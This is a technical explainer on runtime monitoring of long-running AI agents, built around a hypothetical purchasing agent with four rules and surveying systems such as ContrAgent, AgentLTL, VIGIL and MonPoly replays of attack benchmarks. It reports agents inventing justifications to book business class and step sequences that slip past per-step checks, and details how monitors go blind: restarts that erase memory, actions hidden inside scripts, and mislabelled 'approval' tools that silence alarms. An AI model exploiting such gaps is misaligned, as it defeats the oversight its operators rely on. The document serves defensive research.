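# Monitoring long-running AI agents across sessions, restarts and resets

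## Agents without clear episodes, and monitors with memory

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a payment system or a file store, which it operates largely on its own. A monitor is a separate program or model that reads a record of the agent's activity and reports whether the agent has broken a rule. Some agents do one job and stop, but many now work for days or weeks while the software around them restarts them, shortens their working memory and opens new conversations, sometimes many times a day. Many rules depend on what happened before the latest interruption, such as whether a manager approved a payment yesterday or how much money has gone to one supplier this week. To check these rules, a monitor needs memory that lasts longer than the agent's.

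*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-using agent as a model that has a set of functions and selects which to call, with what arguments and in what order. The model works only on the text in its context window, which has a maximum length. A surrounding program, the harness, fills that window with instructions, messages and earlier results, runs the tool calls the model requests and adds their results. Once something drops out of the window, the model can't access it unless the harness or a tool brings it back.

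### A purchasing agent and its four rules

Take an illustrative company whose purchasing agent runs for 30 days. It orders supplies, answers suppliers' messages, pays invoices and arranges deliveries. The company sets it four rules:

- R1: a payment needs an approval for that payee in the previous 24 hours.
- R2: at most 10,000 euros may go to one payee in any 7 days.
- R3: the agent must revoke a temporary credential within 72 hours of creating it.
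- R4: restricted customer data must never reach an outside recipient, even through a saved file.

Suppose that at 16:40 on day 3 of the month, a manager approves payment to a supplier, and the agent pays the supplier 4,000 euros at 09:10 the next morning. It pays the same supplier 3,500 euros on day 6 and another 3,500 on day 9, each time with a new approval. On day 12 the agent creates a temporary login for a delivery firm and never withdraws it. On day 17 it saves an extract from the customer database as a file of delivery notes, and on day 24 it emails that file to the same firm as an attachment.

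R1 holds throughout. R2 fails on day 9, when the payment brings the supplier's total to 11,000 euros in under a week. R3 fails on day 15, when the 72 hours run out and nothing happens. R4 fails on day 24, with an email whose attachment has a harmless name.

### Events, traces and verdicts

Monitors work from events, each of which is one recorded act or message of the agent or its tools. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes an event by an identifier, the component that reported it, a kind, a timestamp and the data. The first payment above would be a tool call, stamped day 4 at 09:10, with payee and amount as its data. A trace is a sequence of events in the order they reach the monitor, which can differ from the order of their timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues include user messages, the model's messages, tool calls and tool results in the trace, but leave out the model's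 internal reasoning.

Ferrando defines a monitor as a set of possible states, a starting state, a function δ that updates the state and a function λ that maps each state to a verdict. When an observation σ arrives, the monitor moves from its current state q to q′ = δ(q, σ) and reports λ(q′). The state q is its only record of the past. For R2, q could be a list of the last seven days' payments to each payee. The monitor would add each new payment, drop those older than seven days, and report "violated" once the listed payments to one payee total more than 10,000 euros.

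A verdict can be satisfied, violated or still undecided, and "undecided" is correct for much of an agent's working life. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), explains that theory treats systems that keep reacting to their surroundings as running forever, while a monitor has only seen a finite beginning. Three weeks of modest payments do not settle R2, because the agent could still breach it tomorrow. Under R3, each new credential creates a separate obligation, which stays undecided until the agent revokes the credential or the 72 hours expire. The monitor can then give a final verdict on that obligation.

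Monitoring long-running agents draws on two lines of work, runtime verification and AI companies' monitoring of their own services. Runtime verification checks a system while it runs. Bollig contrasts it with model checking, which explores every behaviour of a model of the system in advance. Runtime verification can do without such a model and analyses the actual execution, often against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, applied the idea to AI agents by turning their raw inputs and outputs into formal events. Among AI companies, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* explains that when the classifiers trigger, another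 model answers and handles the rest of that conversation. At OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to find misbehaviour by the AI itself, based on how users responded to it. Runtime verification gives exact verdicts on narrow, well-defined rules, while the companies' methods make broad judgements about content that no formula captures. Monitoring R4 requires some of both, since a person or system has to recognise restricted data before a monitor can follow it.

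### Interruptions that do not end a task

Developers have mostly built and tested agents as if work came in episodes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes the usual pattern, in which an agent receives a task, calls tools, delivers a result and resets. Safety reasoning then covers only a single episode, and the agent counts as well behaved if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" when its behaviour depends on state from earlier work, even if it doesn't run continuously. A support agent that carries one customer's case through many conversations and several human operators qualifies. Such agents carry forward open commitments, permissions, credentials and the conditions that trigger later action, as well as memories in the ordinary sense.

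Products of this kind are on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presents agents that a team shares and that run in the cloud when nobody is present. OpenAI followed in September with personal agents called Dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the chat, and that the user can reach the same agent through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

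The software still divides such work into sessions, which are stretches it treats as units, such as a conversation or one run of the process. (Usage varies. One Anthropic service uses "session" to mean the permanent log, which survives every restart.) A boundary is any point where a session ends or the working memory is cut. There are five common kinds of boundary, and their causes have little to do with whether the work is finished.

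A process restart is a weak marker of where an episode ends, because the work can continue after it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which a new harness replaces one that has crashed, fetches the log of past events and resumes from the last one. Other restarts are deliberate. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers reset a coding agent every hour because after a few hours it became less active and often fell into idling loops. Five minutes before each reset, an automatic message told it to update its memory files, which carried the work across. The same agent frequently announced that it was done, and an automatic reply told it to go on, so an agent's own report that it has finished is also a weak marker.

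A new conversation is the second kind. In a November 2025 post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic's engineers wrote that most complex projects do not fit into one context window and that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The agents in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) carry information between sessions in a memory file, which the agent edits and the software loads at the start of every session.

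Compaction replaces the older part of the context with a short summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, it starts either when the developer's program requests it or when the text reaches a set length, and one version runs in the background while the agent keeps working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* documentation also lists cruder variants, such as deleting tool results or keeping only a percentage of the history. A cut triggered by length can happen at any point, including between an approval and the payment that relies on it. *StateM* (2026) reports a 22-hour software development run in which such cuts happened while obligations were still open. A durable record outside the model's context listed those obligations.

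In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, so the task continues by design with a different agent doing it. Anthropic built an application-writing system out of a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and used structured files to carry context between sessions. The task may also move out of sight. Ferrando notes that a delegated task can continue outside the local software, and that receiving progress reports from a remote agent gives no control over it.

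Timers produce by far the most boundaries. The software in *After the Attacker Leaves* wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and prompts it to work through a task list that the agent wrote. 9to5Mac reported that ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can run as often as once an hour. If the purchasing agent woke every half hour, it would start 1,440 times in its 30 days. R1's 24-hour window would span 48 of those starts, and R2's seven-day window would span 336.

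A company could try to solve this by giving every purchase its own session. That would help with some rules but not with R2, which adds up payments from separate purchases. The end of a task, like the end of a session, is the wrong place to stop counting. Each rule sets when its own obligation ends, either when the credential is revoked or when a payment falls out of the seven-day window.

### What a monitor without memory gets wrong

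Many existing safeguards judge one action at a time. Kekatos and colleagues give typical examples: refuse a transfer above a certain amount, allow only the tools on a list, ask the user before any deletion. Each rule depends on the pending call and at most a flag from earlier in the session. Some of these systems do keep state, and with enough custom code a developer can make them check a limited history. But a transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, or a deletion because nobody approved it, and the call itself shows neither fact.

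OpenAI encountered this problem with an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. Its report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes cases in which each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence would not have been approved. The company paused access and built a monitor that reads the entire trajectory and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It published no rates, so the size of the gain is unknown. Other research has made little more progress on long runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees cover only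 single steps or short horizons.

Even a monitor that reads a whole session has too little information when the relevant event happened in an earlier one, however sophisticated its analysis. Suppose a manager approves the supplier at 16:40, the monitor restarts overnight with an empty memory, and the agent pays at 09:10. In a second history, nobody approves anything and the rest is identical. The restarted monitor receives the same input in both histories, so it must return the same verdict, even though R1 holds in the first and fails in the second. Ferrando proves the general result. Let obs(τ) be what the monitor observes of a history τ, and b(τ) the correct answer about it. An exact monitor exists if and only if obs(τ) = obs(τ′) always implies b(τ) = b(τ′). A cautious designer can have the monitor reject every doubtful payment, which prevents the unsafe ones but also blocks some legitimate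 ones, because the monitor still cannot tell them apart.

How the error appears depends on the rule. The table assumes a monitor that restarts with each session and treats any event it has no record of as not having happened.

| Rule | What the monitor has to retain | Result of an empty memory |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Time of the latest approval for each payee | False alarm on a properly approved payment |
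| R2 | Payments to each payee over the last 7 days | Missed breach: the total starts again from zero |
| R3 | Creation time of every credential still in force | Missed breach: no deadline is running |
| R4 | Which saved files contain restricted data | Missed breach: the file looks ordinary |

Only R1 produces false alarms when it fails. Staff would notice a monitor that objected every morning to payments approved the afternoon before, and would probably fix it. The other three failures produce no alarms, and an operator could easily assume that the agent was behaving well.

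If a complete log survives, as in Anthropic's service, a restarted monitor can rebuild its memory by rereading the log from the beginning, though this takes more compute as the log grows. Relying on the agent's memory instead is a worse idea. A compaction summary contains what seemed useful for continuing the work, and *Scaling Managed Agents* acknowledges that it is hard to know which parts of the context later steps will need. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, before it trained them to do better. According to Ferrando, a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of approval. For R1, the monitor therefore needs the manager's approval itself as an event, with its payee and time.

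## Writing obligations that outlast a session

The purchasing agent's rules have gaps when written as plain sentences. R1 does not specify whether one approval covers two payments, and R3 does not specify what a monitor should report if a session ends while a credential is still live. Somebody has to fill these gaps before a program can check the rules, and writing the rules in temporal logic makes the gaps easier to see.

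### R1 to R3 in temporal logic

Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (→). LTL with past operators includes these five:

| Operator | Read aloud | Holds at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| □ A | always A | A holds now and at every later moment |
| ◇ A | eventually A | A holds now or at some later moment |
| A U B | A until B | B holds now or later, and A holds at every moment before that |
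| ◆ A | once A | A holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| A S B | A since B | B holds now or held earlier, and A has held at every moment after that, up to and including now |

"Since" has the same meaning here as in *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026). Business rules also need time bounds and a quantifier. A time bound in square brackets limits the period an operator covers, so ◆[0, 24h] A means that A held at some point in the last 24 hours. The quantifier ∀, "for every", applies a rule to each payee or credential separately. Notation varies between sources. Bollig writes "once" as P, while *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy policies on groups of agents, uses ONCE and measures time in seconds.

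R1 then becomes:

□ ∀p ∀a ( pay(p, a) → ◆[0, 24h] approve(p) )

The formula means that at every moment, for every payee p and amount a, if the agent pays a to p, then someone approved a payment to p in the previous 24 hours. The supplier's first payment passes because it came sixteen and a half hours after the approval. A second payment to the same supplier before 16:40 that afternoon would also pass, so the formula fills one of the gaps, though perhaps not as the company wished. If managers may also withdraw an approval, the part after the arrow becomes ¬withdraw(p) S[0, 24h] approve(p), which means that someone approved p in the last 24 hours and nobody has withdrawn the approval since.

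The variable p matters as much as the time bound. Kekatos and colleagues start from the basic rule "a risky action needs an earlier approval" and note that making it precise can require tying the approval to a specific object and a time window. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that books business trips. The agent must check the distance before booking, and a check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

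Their formula for that rule uses a "weak until", which forbids booking until a distance check happens, and forbids it altogether if the check never happens. This form would be wrong for R1, because approvals go out of date while distances stay the same. Once a manager had approved the supplier on day 3, "no payment until an approval" would be satisfied for good, and every later payment to that supplier would pass. The monitor therefore has to look back for a current approval at each payment, which it can do before the money leaves. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, even apply ordering rules while the model is still writing its tool call.

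R2 needs arithmetic:

□ ∀p ( SUM of a over all ◆[0, 7d] pay(p, a, i) ≤ 10,000 )

The formula says that at every moment, the payments to each payee p in the previous seven days add up to at most 10,000 euros. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that plain past-time temporal logic cannot add numbers, and recommends a metric first-order logic with aggregation or a stream language that can calculate. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes one such logic, which the monitoring tool MonPoly uses and which supports sums, averages, minima and maxima. The extra variable i identifies each payment. Without it, the formula would collect only the distinct amounts that the supplier received, so the two payments of 3,500 euros would count once. The total on day 9 would be 7,500 euros instead of 11,000, and the monitor would miss the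 breach.

R3 looks forward:

□ ∀c ( create(c) → ◇[0, 72h] revoke(c) )

In words: at every moment, for every credential c, if the agent creates c, then it revokes c within the next 72 hours.

### Safety rules, "eventually" rules and deadlines

R1 and R2 are safety rules. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) uses a definition in which every trace that breaks a safety rule has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The third payment on day 9 breaks R2, and nothing the agent does on day 10 can undo the violation.

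Without its 72-hour limit, R3 would be a response rule requiring the agent to eventually revoke every credential it creates. The login is still live on day 15 and may still be live on day 300, but the agent could revoke it the next day. No finite part of the trace can establish a breach, so if the agent never stops, an alarm would never be justified. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a company that must eventually pay every valid invoice. The company complies whether it pays at once or months later.

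A monitor cannot confirm such a rule either. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A later request that goes unanswered can overturn a verdict of "satisfied", and a late grant can overturn a verdict of "violated". Ferrando and Cardoso built a tool that detects when no further observation can settle the verdict and makes the monitor report "give up". For a rover that must always eventually return to inspect a certain tank, the monitor only ever reports "give up".

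A deadline solves the problem. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety rule, because time keeps moving. Amara and colleagues turn this into a test for formulas. A monitor can catch every violation if each "until" without a time limit is under an odd number of negations, once "eventually A" is written as "true until A" and "always A" as "not eventually not A". In R3, the opening "always" expands to one unlimited "until" under one negation, which passes. The "until" in the revocation clause has a time limit, so the test doesn't apply to it. Without the 72 hours, that "until" would be unlimited and under two negations, so the formula would fail.

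The monitor must also receive clock updates while the agent is idle. R3 fails on day 15 because nothing happens, and a monitor that runs only when the agent acts would not report the breach until the agent's next action, however late that is.

### Verdicts on a trace that has not ended

Alamdari and colleagues call a rule satisfied if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, violated if every continuation violates it, and undecided otherwise. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) splits "undecided" in two, according to whether the rule would be satisfied or violated if the trace stopped now. Suppose the agent creates the delivery firm's login at 10:00 on day 12.

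| Rule and moment | Three values | Four values |
|---|---|---|
| R2 on day 8, after 7,500 euros to the supplier | Undecided | Currently satisfied |
| R3 for this login, day 12 at 10:01 | Undecided | Currently violated |
| R3 for this login, if the agent revokes it on day 13 | Satisfied | Permanently satisfied |
| R3 for this login, day 15 at 10:01, still live | Violated | Permanently violated |

The name "currently violated" is misleading, because nothing has gone wrong at 10:01 on day 12. The obligation is pending, which Anand and colleagues call an "open duty". An alarm on every verdict containing the word "violated" would sound whenever the agent created a credential. The distinction is still useful because it separates R2, where the agent has no pending obligation, from R3, where it has one.

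A monitor can compute these verdicts by progression, which means rewriting the rule after each event into whatever remains to be fulfilled. Once the agent has created the login, the remainder of R3 is "revoke this login by 10:00 on day 15, and keep R3 for every later credential". Winkler and colleagues' procedure rewrites the rule twice per event, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it went on. If the rule would hold at an immediate end, the procedure checks whether any continuation could still break it; if the rule would fail, it checks whether any continuation could still fulfil it. The usual alternative is to build an automaton for the rule in advance. In Winkler and colleagues' tests on rules without arithmetic, progression handled 18% more cases, though automata ran about twice as fast where both methods finished. Progression is practical for long-running agents because the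 remainder is a readable statement of the agent's remaining obligations, which software can save when a session ends.

### ContrAgent and the end of a session

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) built a complete system of this type, ContrAgent, described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. It checks tool calls without using a language model.

It starts with predicates, which are fixed tests on a call and on what the session has accumulated. Some are structural, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, an argument matches a pattern or the caller holds a permission. Others compare a number, such as the amount in an argument or the count of calls so far, with a limit.

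Authors combine the predicates into assume-guarantee contracts, in which the assumption is what the agent's surroundings must supply and the guarantee is what the agent must then do. For R1, the assumption could be that the approval service returns valid records, and the guarantee that the agent pays only with an approval. If the assumption permanently fails, the contract becomes idle and the agent gets no blame. If the guarantee permanently fails while the assumption has not, the contract fails. In every other case it stays active. A language model can draft the formulas from a policy document, and the system translates each one back into plain language for a person to review.

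Each assumption and each guarantee then corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that moves from one to another as events arrive. Separate counters hold running totals, which keeps the automaton finite. At run time, ContrAgent uses progression instead of building the whole automaton, so the computation needed for each check does not grow with the length of the trace. It checks a proposed call before the tool runs. In the paper's example, an approval has arrived and the limit is 42 dollars. The agent proposes a refund of 50 dollars, which violates the contract, so ContrAgent blocks it. The agent receives a short explanation and can try something else.

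Response rules without a deadline need separate treatment, because no event can break them. When a session ends, ContrAgent lists every pending guarantee, prompts the agent to fulfil them, and counts any left unfulfilled as failures. This makes sense for a customer-service conversation, where a confirmation not sent by the end will probably never be sent.

For R3, closing the case when the session ends produces a false alarm. If the purchasing agent creates the login at 10:00 on day 12 and its session ends at 10:20, the contract fails 71 hours and 40 minutes before the deadline. It would also fail if the agent went on to revoke the login on day 13, as R3 allows, so the alarm doesn't show whether the agent keeps the rule. An agent that followed the reminder would lock out the delivery firm before the delivery. And if the next session starts with a fresh copy of the contract, the monitor misses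 the real breach on day 15, as any monitor that restarts empty would. ContrAgent does have a predicate for the time since an event, but the paper describes it as a software extension outside the formal model, and the case still closes when the session ends.

MENTOR has a similar problem. It blocks the agent's "done" call while an obligation is open, which works for booking a single trip. But under R3, this would force the purchasing agent to revoke the login early or keep its session open for up to three days. For long-running agents, the obligation should stay pending when the session ends.

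Within single sessions, ContrAgent did well. SOPBench tests whether an agent follows written procedures in seven customer-service domains, on some tasks that the procedures permit and others that they forbid. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
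| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt's blocking rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. That 98% did not carry over to a replay of recorded runs from 23 models, where the contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs overall and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The authors attribute the misses to rules the contracts did not cover. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs.

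Three other benchmarks used recorded runs only. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in text that tools return, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, ContrAgent identified unsafe behaviour with 97% precision and 87% recall. τ²-bench scores customer-service agents by their final result alone. By that measure, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it completed no task four times without breaking a procedure. This is mostly because one rule bans sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the shares of tasks completed four times with no breach are 59%, 26% and 19%. The models are old, and none of the four benchmarks includes an obligation that outlives its session, so the results do not test the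 problem with R3.

### AgentLTL and the order of steps

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, handle response rules differently. Their language has the future operators of LTL and can quantify over data in the trace, such as every file the agent opened. Before each tool call, their software checks only the rules that a finite trace can break. It leaves the "eventually" rules until the run is complete and then scores the whole trace. This avoids premature alarms, but for an agent that works for a month, someone still has to decide when the run is complete.

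The score is 1 minus the ratio of the broken rules' weight to the weight of all rules, so an agent gets partial credit. To show where agents go wrong, the tasks cover twelve kinds of procedure with loops, branches and lists, requiring between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do simple integer arithmetic and have names like tool_a, so general knowledge doesn't help. Seven models attempted the tasks, each with 360 runs per setting.

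Agents had the most trouble making calls in the right order. Depending on the model, runs passed 11% to 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls, compared with 86% to 98% of the checks on how often the agent called each tool. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it followed the correct procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94% of answers right but passed 15% of the sequence checks, while Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-best compliance score but got only 43% of answers right. This matters for a rule like R1 because the final balance is the same whether a payment comes before or after its approval.

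Compliance rose for five of the seven models when a bad call was blocked with a warning but allowed through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. A stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, lowered compliance for three. The score also served as half of the reward in training a small model, Qwen3-4B. On the full benchmark, the model's compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and its correct answers from 13% to 57%, while its average run fell from about 50 tool calls to 9. This training was tried on only one model and on artificial tasks.

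AgentLTL's rules do not cover clock time. The language can require one call to occur within a certain number of steps of another, but a step limit cannot replace R3's 72 hours because an idle agent takes no steps.

### Rules about meaning

The predicates in these systems mostly check surface features, such as a tool's name, an argument's text or a number. Anand and colleagues found that when travel rules required an "urgent reason" for booking business class, agents often invented one and tried to book. A predicate that only checks whether the reason field contains text would accept the invented reason.

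R4 has the same weakness. Its temporal part is short:

□ ∀f ∀r ( send(f, r) ∧ outside(r) → ¬◆ restricted(f) )

This formula means that the agent never sends an outside recipient a file that has ever held restricted data. The predicate restricted(f) is hard to evaluate because a file's name doesn't show what the file contains. ContrAgent can match values that the agent copies from one place to another, but it can no longer match them once the model has reworded them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an agent that arranges medical evacuations and must keep casualty records within approved systems. A separate check of the text decides which records contain personal details, and the rules about time and place need this check to identify the records they protect.

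Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label each step, for example as "payment confirmed", and temporal logic to check the order of the labels. Models judging alone became much less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. When models only labelled the steps, even small ones matched or beat frontier models judging alone. This is encouraging for agents whose approvals and payments lie days apart. However, the proof that the verdicts are correct assumes perfect labels, and a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict even if the logic is applied correctly.

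Mistakes can also enter when someone translates a policy into formulas, a step Dantas and colleagues regard as the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Those figures may not carry over to temporal logic, but a valid formula with the wrong meaning is hard to spot. In MENTOR, one model writes the formulas, another writes sample traces with the expected verdicts, and a program reports every disagreement. MENTOR treats agreement as some evidence of a correct translation, but not proof.

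### Choosing scope, trigger, discharge and expiry

An author can avoid most of the errors above by making four choices for each obligation before writing any formula.

1. Choose the scope, meaning the thing whose history counts. A session is the right scope for a rule that the agent must greet a customer before discussing anything else. A task suits MENTOR's rule that the trip must be booked. Money rules usually belong to a payee or an account, often together with a stretch of calendar time.
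2. Choose the trigger, the event that creates the obligation or calls for a check.
3. Choose what discharges the obligation, and require the same payee, credential or file as in the trigger. Include legitimate cancellations, such as a supplier withdrawing an invoice that the agent was due to pay.
4. Choose when the obligation expires, and whether expiry means a breach or simply that the event no longer counts.

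For the purchasing agent, the choices look like this:

| Rule | Scope | Trigger | Discharge | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Payee | A payment | An approval in the previous 24 hours | None: the monitor decides at the payment |
| R2 | Payee, over a rolling 7 days | A payment | None: the total must stay within the limit | Each payment stops counting after 7 days |
| R3 | Credential | Its creation | Its revocation | A breach after 72 hours |
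| R4 | Data and every file that holds it | Saving restricted data | None, unless the data stops being restricted | None |

The word "session" does not appear in the table. Rules that use calendar time also need careful wording. R2 covers any seven days, so its window moves with each payment. If it used calendar weeks instead and a new week began on day 8, the supplier's payments would be split into totals of 7,500 and 3,500 euros and would no longer breach the rule.

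Whoever writes an obligation should then test it by running the monitor on two short traces, one that keeps the rule and one that breaks it. Each trace should have a session boundary between the trigger and the discharge or deadline. Moving or removing that boundary should not change either verdict unless the chosen scope is the session itself. ContrAgent's end-of-session rule would fail this test on the trace that keeps R3.

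## Recording events a monitor can rely on

The formulas for R1 to R3 refer to payments, approvals and credentials, but an agent's log lists tool calls, each with a name, some arguments and a result. The same act can appear in several forms. The purchasing agent might pay a supplier through a payment tool, a shell command or a line in a batch file for the bank. A program has to recognise all three as payments before a monitor can apply R2. If it misclassifies one, the monitor can reach the wrong verdict even with a correct formula.

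### Turning tool calls into typed events

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts every call into a typed event with an action, a set of named arguments, a status (success or error) and a short record of the output. The first payment to the supplier would become the action "pay" with the payee and 4,000 euros as its arguments, whichever tool the agent used. Because the arguments have names, a rule can refer to "the payee" without depending on how each tool orders its inputs. The status matters for R2 because a payment that the bank rejected should not count towards the 10,000 euros.

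A monitor's accuracy depends heavily on arguments. Li and colleagues tested their monitor on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a written rule. It caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. When they stopped extracting arguments from commands and scripts, those figures fell to 63.9% and 78.0%. Without the payee argument, a monitor for R1 could not match an approval to a payment.

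Some of an agent's actions are never recorded as events. In one violation that the monitor missed, the agent ran a script that created an archive and then deleted the original file, skipping the integrity check that the rule required in between. The log recorded only the call that started the script, not the actions inside it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks each proposed call against a formal policy before the tool runs and, as a precaution, blocks any call whose effects it cannot determine. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, it blocked 5,792 calls for this reason, almost half of them general shell commands. But 2,323 of the blocked calls came from tasks that contained no attack.

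Gaps in the record are especially harmful for rules that detect when something has not happened. Li and colleagues assume that the trace is complete, so they infer that an act missing from it did not occur. R3 relies on this assumption when it raises an alarm on day 15 because the log contains no revocation. If the agent had revoked the login on day 13 from inside a script, the log would miss it and the alarm would be false. If the agent had also created the login inside a script, the deadline would never start.

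The conversion can also introduce timing errors. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* warns that each tool call must become exactly one point in time in the monitor's input, or the time windows drift without any error message.

### Replaying recorded runs through MonPoly

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much a monitor can detect from the records that agent benchmarks already publish. They converted recorded runs from three collections into typed events and replayed the events through MonPoly. AgentDojo supplied 6,803 usable runs of GPT-4o. Of these, 123 were benign and 6,680 contained an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them. STAC supplied 483 attack chains, in which a series of ordinary-looking calls leads to a harmful one. R-Judge supplied 571 records, 301 unsafe and 270 safe.

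The monitor checked five generic obligations, all of which say that a certain type of risky action needs an approval earlier in the trace. For destructive actions the formula is:

□ ∀a ( destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a) )

A program assigned the types from keywords in tool names. A tool with "delete" or "purge" in its name counted as destructive, and one with "confirm" or "consent" counted as an approval. In one STAC chain, the agent searched a database, read from it, called a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then called delete. The program dropped the two read-only calls and passed on an approval followed by a destructive action, so the monitor raised no alarm. But R1 requires a manager's approval, and the agent had only called a tool with "confirm" in its name.

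On AgentDojo, the five obligations performed as follows:

| Action that needs an earlier approval | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying something, such as deleting or cancelling | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Removing a protection, such as disabling or unlocking | 0% | 0% |
| Committing money | 26.8% | 13.0% |
| Sending data out | 27.9% | 10.6% |
| Operating a device or changing a setting | 16.2% | 6.5% |
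| Any of the five | 70.1% | 29.3% |

On STAC, the monitor flagged the harmful final step in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. Three other monitoring programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, also flagged 347, so the misses come from the events and the rules, not from a fault in MonPoly. In the 136 missed chains, the last action, such as changing a calendar, fell outside the five types. The monitor did worse on R-Judge, flagging 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, because most of the harms there depend on what a text means, as with unsafe advice.

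An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes early enough. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an obligation fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it fired at that call, which is early enough if the monitor can hold the call back. On STAC, an alarm came before the last step in only 11.8% of chains.

The 29.3% figure is rough because it comes from just 123 benign runs, and its 95% confidence interval is 22.0% to 37.8%. Even 22.0% would be far too high for blocking payments automatically. Kekatos and colleagues consider the generic obligations suitable for selecting runs for human review.

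### How a typing error silences a monitor

The study's first results were wrong because it misclassified two kinds of tool call. Its keyword list included "ack", meant to match tools that acknowledge something, but "ack" also occurs in "Slack". As a result, 595 calls that invited people to a Slack workspace or removed them from it counted as approvals, and each suppressed every later alarm in the same run. The second error added alarms instead of suppressing them, because tools that only listed past transactions counted as payments. Correcting both errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the benign firing rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

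An act wrongly classified as risky causes a false alarm, which somebody will probably investigate, but one wrongly classified as an approval suppresses alarms, and nothing draws attention to the error. If a monitor's memory lasts a month, a single false approval could excuse actions for weeks unless the rule has a time limit, as R1 does.

To see how much the typing mattered, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the detection results. The keywords gave the right type for 47 of them. They also repeated the replay with three alternative typings. On AgentDojo, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and benign firing from 26.0% to 43.9%, and the two rose together. On STAC, detection ranged from 61.7% to 73.1%.

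Labels for more complex behaviour have similar problems. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) audited a detector that counts a step as "verification" if the agent repeats an earlier call. An agent stuck in a loop therefore appears to be checking its work carefully, and the detector doesn't count it as verification when an agent recovers from an error by a different route. A company can avoid much of this with its own tools by listing each tool's type instead of guessing it from the name, and by having someone check the list whenever a tool changes.

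### Missing approvals and timestamps

Better typing would not have fixed the five generic obligations, because the AgentDojo traces contained no approvals. Without approvals, a formula that looks for "a risky action without an earlier approval" flags every risky action. The temporal part of the formula has no effect, and a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. This explains the many false alarms, since legitimate tasks also involve sending emails and moving money.

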